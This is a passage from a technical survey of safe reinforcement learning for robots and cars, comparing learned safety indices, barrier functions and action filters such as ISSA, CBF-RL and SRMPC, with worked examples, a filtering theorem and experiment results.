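They then tested the original index without adaptation. With either the 3.5 kg or the 5.9 kg payload, it failed to guarantee a return to the safe set in only two of 1,000 random states. On the real robot, however, it succeeded in 11 of 15 runs, while the adapted indices succeeded in all 23. In one of the failed runs, the filter's program had no solution when the robot was close to its top speed, and the robot hit the obstacle. States where the index fails can occur more often on a robot's actual routes than they appear in a uniform sample.

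The proof applies to the model, which Yun and colleagues fitted beforehand to motion data for each payload. On average, the fit explained a little over 78% of the variation. The proof does not account for the rest, and it assumes continuous time. Even with the adapted index, the robot came closer than the 1 m limit. Yun and colleagues counted the runs as consistent with the guarantee after allowing a margin of 0.375 m, the furthest the robot had moved in one time step. At its top speed of 1.3 m/s and 30 control steps per second, the robot should move only about 0.04 m per step, so the duration of a step alone does not explain such a large margin.

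### Searching for failures on a learned model

*Whole-Body Safe Control of Robotic Systems with Koopman Neural Dynamics* (Jung, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026) tunes an index without equations of motion. The paper trains a neural network to add variables to the robot's state so that the enlarged state changes linearly from step to step. This is a Koopman model, named after the operator that represents nonlinear motion in linear form. The rate of change of φ is then linear in the control, so the best control for lowering φ is always at a corner of the allowed range, and a program needs to check only the corners.

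Their robot was an arm with seven joints, each of which takes a speed command. Because the control sets speed directly, an index for this arm does not need a closing-speed term:

φ = d_min^n − d^n + β·d

Training alternates between a critic and a learner. The critic searches for positions near an obstacle where no single corner control stops φ from rising for all the links close to that obstacle. The learner then changes n and β to reduce those failures, with a penalty for moving far from hand-chosen starting values. As in CRABS, the search does not depend on which states an agent visits.

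Jung and colleagues counted how often the controller's optimisation problem had no solution in 4,000 steps:

| Obstacles | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One moving | 108 (2.7%) | 42 (1.1%) |
| One moving, seven fixed | 632 (15.8%) | 113 (2.8%) |

Tuning removed most of the failures, but an index that leaves any of them is not valid. Two features of the method help explain the remaining failures. The critic stops after ten attempts, and training ends if it has not found its quota of counterexamples, such as 50. The critic also searches where the arm is about 0.2 m from the obstacle, the required clearance, although the tuned index's boundary φ = 0 can lie elsewhere. Jung and colleagues chose the first to avoid distorting the index for states that no index could fix, and the second to test the clearance that matters physically.

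The designer needs data on the robot's motion and its control limits, but the reliability of the resulting index depends on the accuracy of the learned model. After further training on data from the real arm, the model's error in the position of the arm's tip averaged 0.031 m and reached 0.143 m, more than two-thirds of the required clearance. The method does not account for this error when it tests the index. Jung and colleagues also note that an index based only on position may be inadequate when things move quickly.

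### From sampled transitions to whole regions

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) addresses unvisited states by proving a condition for whole regions from samples at their corners. The method needs no equations of motion, but it does need a Lipschitz constant L for the system, which limits how far apart two nearby states can be after one step, relative to how far apart they and their controls were before it.

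They join the sampled states into a mesh of triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and learn a barrier function W that is linear on each cell. As with φ, the safe set is where W ≤ 0. At every corner x of a cell, some sampled control must lead to a next state x' with

W(x') − γ·W(x) + b·L·c < 0

Here γ ≥ 0 is a number the method learns for each cell, b bounds the slope of W, and c is the size of the cell. Without the last term, this would be an ordinary barrier condition at the corner. The term b·L·c covers the most the result could change between corners, so if the inequality holds at every corner, it holds throughout the cell.

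If b = 1, L = 1.2 and c = 0.05, the extra margin is 0.06. From a corner with W = −0.2 and γ = 0.5, an ordinary condition would require the next value to be below −0.1, while this one requires it to be below −0.16. Halving the distance between samples halves the margin. The grid check by Jin and colleagues uses the same idea, but it needs dense samples everywhere, while this method needs them only where the condition is hard to meet.

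The method also avoids the problem with constants. W must be positive outside the mesh, which lies within the allowed states, so it cannot be negative everywhere. W can still be positive in every state, but then the safe set is empty and the designer can see that the method has certified nothing.

Because of the margin, the method can certify only sets whose boundary states can move strictly inwards. The index φ = 1 − d + v²/10 from the braking example describes the largest safe set exactly, but at that set's boundary full braking holds φ at zero without decreasing it. The method could therefore certify only a smaller set.

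Strong and colleagues tested the method on two systems, each with two state dimensions. For a linear system with a control input, the safe set was close to the largest possible one. For a nonlinear system without a control input, it was larger than one they had obtained from a known model. Building the mesh becomes difficult beyond about six dimensions. Newer algorithms can handle 17 dimensions, which is still far fewer than the number of sensor readings in Safety Gym.

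The guarantee also depends on L being large enough. Engineers can estimate L from data, but the estimate may be too low if the system behaves more abruptly between samples, for instance where a tyre starts to slip. The samples must also cover the region around the boundary of the safe set, including states outside the set. Collecting these samples is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical machine it would mean entering some of the states that the certificate is meant to prevent.

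## Whether to train the condition in, filter actions, or do both

SSAC and FAC-SIS enforce a valid index by training the decrease condition into the policy, while ISSA does so by checking each action the policy proposes. In the SSAC paper, Ma and colleagues argue for training because a filter finds the best safe action at one state, whereas constrained training searches for the best safe policy.

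Supporters of filters object that a trained policy has no backup when its network errs. If the policy brakes at 4 m/s² where the condition requires 4.8, nothing corrects the braking. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues add in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that methods that limit expected cost allow failures on individual runs. This second objection applies only partly to SSAC, which has a constraint at every state but can still fail at a rare one.

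### A theorem about learning with a filter in place

Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a filter need not reduce the reward a policy can eventually earn if the policy trains with the filter in place and the filter is permissive enough.

Let Ω be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. An action is safe at a state in Ω if every next state it could lead to is also in Ω. A perfect filter has two properties:

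1. Whatever action the policy proposes, the filter returns a safe action.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter returns it unchanged.

The filter becomes part of the environment. The agent proposes an action a, the machine executes filter(s, a), and the agent receives the reward for the executed action. With this setup, the agent never leaves Ω, however bad its policy is during training. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered problem. If the policy it finds is within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy's return.

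The last part follows from the equation for the best achievable return V from each state:

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, filter(s, a)) + γ·E[V(s')] }

As a runs through all actions, filter(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, because the first property keeps unsafe actions out and the second ensures that no safe action is missing. The equation is therefore the same as the one for the best safe policy, where the maximum covers only safe actions. Because γ is below 1, it has a single solution, so the two best returns are equal.

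This answers the first objection to filters, but only for policies trained with them. In the earlier example that started 10 m from the obstacle, a vehicle that braked early incurred a lower total penalty than one that waited for the filter to intervene. If the penalty for the filter's braking is counted during training, training favors braking early. The replacement action doesn't have to be the nearest safe one. The theorem would still hold if a perfect filter replaced every unsafe action with full braking, although the policy might learn more slowly.

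The objection still holds for a filter added to a finished controller. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that such a filter can make a stable system circle endlessly, diverge or come to rest in the wrong place. To prevent this, they use simulated runs to optimise the controller and parts of the filter together, with a separate constraint that keeps the unfiltered controller stable throughout. In obstacle-avoidance simulations, this removed resting points that had trapped the system. The method covers only linear systems with linear controllers.

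### How permissive the filter must be

Few practical filters have the second property. In the braking example, a filter with the valid index φ = 1 − d + v makes a vehicle at 5 m/s start braking at 6 m instead of 3.5 m. The speed can then never exceed d − 1, so getting from 6 m to 1.5 m takes at least 2.3 seconds, however long the policy is trained. A perfect filter would allow full speed until 3.5 m and then full braking, which takes about 1.05 seconds.

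When the set where φ ≤ 0 equals Ω and the dynamics are deterministic, the decrease condition allows every safe action, but the stricter barrier condition blocks some of them.

The proof extends to imperfect filters because the equation requires only that the filter return exactly the actions it allows, even if Ω is not the largest safe set. If a filter allows exactly the actions that meet the decrease condition for a valid index, the best policy in the filtered environment is the best policy that meets the condition everywhere. SSAC tries to find the same policy. With the same valid index, the two approaches therefore have the same best return, and an overcautious index reduces it equally for both. The nearly equal final rewards of SSAC and PPO-ISSA fit this result.

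The theorem also requires every episode to start in Ω and the filter to stay the same throughout training. An index that is still being learned, as in FAC-SIS, would change the filter, so the proof would not cover it. The theorem concerns only the eventual return and gives no bound on training time.

### Experiments with imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested two filters with the Car robot in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a target among four pillars inside a walled square. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for moving fast along a circle near the walls. They could not compute Ω because the observations had more than 40 dimensions and the equations of motion were unavailable. They used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy for keeping the robot safe and a value function that estimates whether that policy can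 do so.

The value-based filter uses only this learned function to check the proposed action, and switches to the fallback if the action looks unsafe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the robot comes to a near standstill without a violation. Since a stationary robot stays safe in these tasks, a successful simulation proves that a safe continuation exists.

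They ran each method with five seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. They compared the filters with CPO and with plain soft actor-critic, whose episodes ended when a violation occurred.

| Method | Violations while training on the task | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None in either task | Equal to soft actor-critic on Goal, highest on Circle |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either baseline | Equal to soft actor-critic on both tasks |
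| Soft actor-critic | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | As above |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Lower on both within the step limit |

On Circle, the rollout-based filter also led to much faster learning. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near the walls causes many crashes without a filter, so preventing those crashes leaves more useful data. When they trained CPO until it converged, it caught up with the other methods on Goal but stayed below the rollout-based filter on Circle. CPO had smaller networks, which made the comparison unequal. The appendix lists 64 units per layer for CPO and 256 for soft actor-critic, although the main text describes the networks as equally large for all methods.

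As with CRABS, the violation counts start late. They exclude the 2 million steps used to train the fallback policy, which is 20 times the step limit for Goal. Engineers can reuse the filter for other tasks if the robot and the forbidden states stay the same, but a physical robot would need another way to obtain the fallback policy.

Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout-based filter blocks a safe action if the learned fallback cannot stop the robot afterwards, even if a better fallback could. The results therefore show that an imperfect filter can be permissive enough on two tasks. They also weaken the case against trained policies, because the value-based filter failed due to errors in its network, just as a trained policy does. The rollout-based filter did not fail because it checked each action in an exact simulator.

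### CBF-RL: filtering during training and then removing the filter

A filter needs accurate measurements and computing time at every step, and both are scarce on a walking robot. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a filter during training to try to produce a policy that no longer needs it. They write the barrier function h by hand and apply it to a simplified model of the robot. In this model the policy sets the velocity v directly, so h needs no closing-speed term. For an obstacle, h is the distance from the robot's edge to the obstacle's edge.

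The barrier condition is ∇h·v ≥ −α·h, where α sets how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. Because this is a single linear condition, the filter can compute the nearest safe action with the closed formula given earlier, which is fast enough for thousands of parallel simulations. For example, if α = 1 and the proposed action would drive a robot at 1 m/s towards an obstacle 0.4 m away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.4 m/s before the simulator executes the action.

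The training reward also gains a term that depends on the action before filtering:

min{∇h·v_policy + α·h, 0} + exp(−‖v_policy − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

Here σ is a scale for the correction, not the safety margin of the index. The first part is the amount by which the proposal breaks the barrier condition, −0.6 in the example. The rest becomes more negative as the filter's correction grows, but never falls below −1. With the paper's σ of 0.5, it is −0.76 in the example. In the navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiply the whole term by 100, whereas the penalty for a collision is only 1.

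That weight acts as a multiplier, but it is the same at every state. Unlike a uniform multiplier in SSAC, a large weight does not make the policy overcautious in safe states, because CBF-RL penalises only violations and corrections and does not reward slack. However, the designer has to choose a weight that is large enough everywhere, whereas a multiplier network is supposed to learn this.

To separate the effects of the filter and the reward term, Yang and colleagues trained four versions on a simulated task in which a point robot crosses a field of obstacles. They tested each on 1,000 random layouts.

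| Used in training | Success with the filter at deployment | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained with no protection. The theorem's setting explains why. If the filter turns proposals of 1 m/s and 0.4 m/s into the same 0.4 m/s, both earn the same reward, and the policy has no reason to prefer the safe one unless the added reward term distinguishes them. Training with a filter alone can therefore produce a policy that is optimal with the filter but dangerous without it.

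Most of the safety that remained after the filter's removal seems to come from this reward term. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is well within what chance could produce over 1,000 layouts. The gap was wider when the task included random disturbances to the robot's velocity, with 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the reward term alone. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

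Yang and colleagues conclude that their policies can operate safely without a filter, but removing it in this test raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. That may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into a box. If the machine can run the filter, though, these figures are no reason to remove it.

They also prove that when the continuous-time formula is used in simulations with short time steps, the standard lower bound on h still holds, up to an error that vanishes as the step shrinks. The proof covers the simplified model, in which the robot moves exactly as commanded, but not a legged robot.

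The physical tests used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with a policy that set the positions of its twelve lower-body joints 50 times a second. The policy came straight from simulation and ran without a filter. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and steered around them even when its velocity commands pointed at them. For stairs, h was the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. The robot climbed steps 0.3 m high while sensing only its own body, whereas with a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on them. It also climbed two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors. These were demonstrations, with no count of trials or failures.

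### SRMPC: a trained policy that guides a planner

A planner can also act as the second layer of protection. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) combines a planner with a policy that has its own multiplier network, for driving on a three-lane motorway. They presented the work at a conference in 2023 and posted it online in December 2025.

The policy, PPO-L-SI, extends PPO with an index of the same form as SafeMR's. For cars in other lanes, ḋ leaves out the speed along the road, so that overtaking does not count as an approach. The cost of each step is

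c = max{g(s, a), −0.1}

where g is again the amount by which an action misses the decrease condition. Without the limit of −0.1, a policy could keep lowering its cost by staying ever further from other cars.

Fischer and colleagues learn the multiplier with a network of the same kind as PPO's value function, which maps a state to a number. Training uses the loss

E[−v(s) + λ(s)·v_c(s)]

where v(s) is the expected return and v_c(s) is the expected total of future costs, less the permitted amount. As in SSAC, the policy lowers this loss and the multiplier network raises it, so λ(s) grows where v_c is positive and falls towards zero where v_c is negative, until complementary slackness holds. As in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, a multiplier above a set threshold marks a state where the constraint cannot be met.

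SSAC's critic covers a single step, but v_c sums c over many. Since c can be negative, negative values at later steps can offset an earlier violation. Without discounting, a step with c = 0.3 followed by three with c = −0.1 sums to zero. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint on v_c and still violate the decrease condition at some steps.

The planner uses model predictive control, as PECTS does. To run in real time, it replaces the curved constraints with linear ones and solves a quadratic program. The linear constraints are accurate only near a reference trajectory, normally the planner's previous plan. Each new plan therefore stays close to the last one, and a car that has planned to stay behind a lorry may never find a plan to overtake it. SRMPC instead simulates the trained policy forward and uses the resulting trajectory as the reference. The planner can then find a plan in a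 different lane, though it does not have to follow the reference.

Fischer and colleagues ran each method for 1,000 episodes of up to 400 steps. An episode failed if the car hit another vehicle or left the road. Cars started about 25 m apart in light traffic and 15 m apart in dense traffic.

| Traffic | Method | Failed episodes | Return per step | Average speed (target 25 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
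| Light | PPO-L-SI | 30.8% | −13.4 | 23.11 |
| Light | Planner alone | 62.5% | −5.1 | 24.38 |
| Light | SRMPC | 21.5% | −3.1 | 24.63 |
| Dense | PPO-L-SI | 54.0% | −16.4 | 22.47 |
| Dense | Planner alone | 78.8% | −2.4 | 24.79 |
| Dense | SRMPC | 35.3% | −4.0 | 24.47 |

The policy and planner together were safer than either alone in both kinds of traffic, with about a third fewer failures than PPO-L-SI, but they still failed in more than one episode in five. The planner cannot firmly guarantee safety because it may relax its collision constraints, with a penalty, whenever it cannot satisfy them all. The policy's failures support the objection that a trained constraint guarantees nothing, although they do not show which part of the method was at fault. Fischer and colleagues chose the index by hand and did not prove it valid. The index and multiplier helped, since PPO-L-SI ended training with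 less than half the failures of plain PPO.

### What each arrangement needs

The choice often depends on what engineers have available. ISSA, for example, needs a resettable simulator. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) replaces the simulator with a Gaussian process, a model learned from data that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It selects index parameters so that a safe action always exists under the learned model, then searches for that action much as ISSA does. From a state with φ ≤ 0, the next state also has φ ≤ 0 with probability 1 − δ, where δ is a small permitted risk.

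| Arrangement | Model of the motion | Resettable simulator | Work at each step after training | Index or barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAC | None | No | Run the policy | Must be valid beforehand |
| FAC-SIS | None | No | Run the policy | Learned, from a given formula |
| CRABS | Learned, for training | No | Run the certified policy | Learned for the current policy |
| ISSA | Simulator in place of equations | Training and run time | Search for a safe action | Must be valid beforehand |
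| Gaussian-process safeguard | Learned, for training and run time | No | Search for a safe action | Chosen to suit the learned model |
| Rollout-based filter | Simulator in place of equations | Training and run time | Simulate up to 100 steps | None, but needs a fallback and a known safe state |
| CBF-RL, filter removed | Simplified, for training | No | Run the policy | Handwritten, must be valid |
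| CBF-RL, filter kept | Simplified, for training and run time | No | Run the policy and evaluate one formula | Handwritten, must be valid |
| SRMPC | Vehicle model at run time | Run time, to simulate the policy from the current state | Simulate the policy and solve a quadratic program | Handwritten, for training the policy only |

The methods that only run a policy after training need the least computation, but they cannot correct the policy's mistakes. Keeping CBF-RL's filter adds very little computation, because the simplified model reduces the optimisation to one formula. Fischer and colleagues did not measure how long SRMPC takes to run, because their traffic simulator was slow. For real-time use, they propose a smaller policy network and a faster simulator.

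### A jointly learned index as a run-time filter

CBF-RL combines training and filtering, using a handwritten barrier and a fixed penalty. SRMPC combines a multiplier network with a planner, but the planner has its own collision constraints and never checks the index. A more direct combination would learn the index and policy together, then use the index to filter the policy's actions. Ma and colleagues do not describe testing this with FAC-SIS. They also do not specify whether a trained policy or a filter chose the actions in their 100 test runs, so the learned index's success in those runs does not show how well it would work in a filter.

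Combining training with a filter could catch the policy's errors without a designer having to find a valid index. But a filter must predict φ(s') for actions the policy has not taken, and FAC-SIS does not learn a model that could do this. The filter could use the critic Q_c instead and choose the nearest action for which Q_c(s, a) ≤ 0. However, the critic is trained mostly on the policy's own actions, so a search for the nearest acceptable action would tend to select actions whose violations the critic underestimates. A resettable simulator would avoid this problem, but FAC-SIS was meant to remove the need for one.

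Any flaw in the index would also affect a filter, and the filter's corrections could lead the robot to states that the policy rarely visited in training. A useful experiment would freeze the learned index, run the FAC-SIS policy with and without the filter in a resettable simulator, and measure collisions, lost reward and the number of steps at which the filter found no acceptable action. It would then repeat the comparison with a policy that was not used in learning the index.
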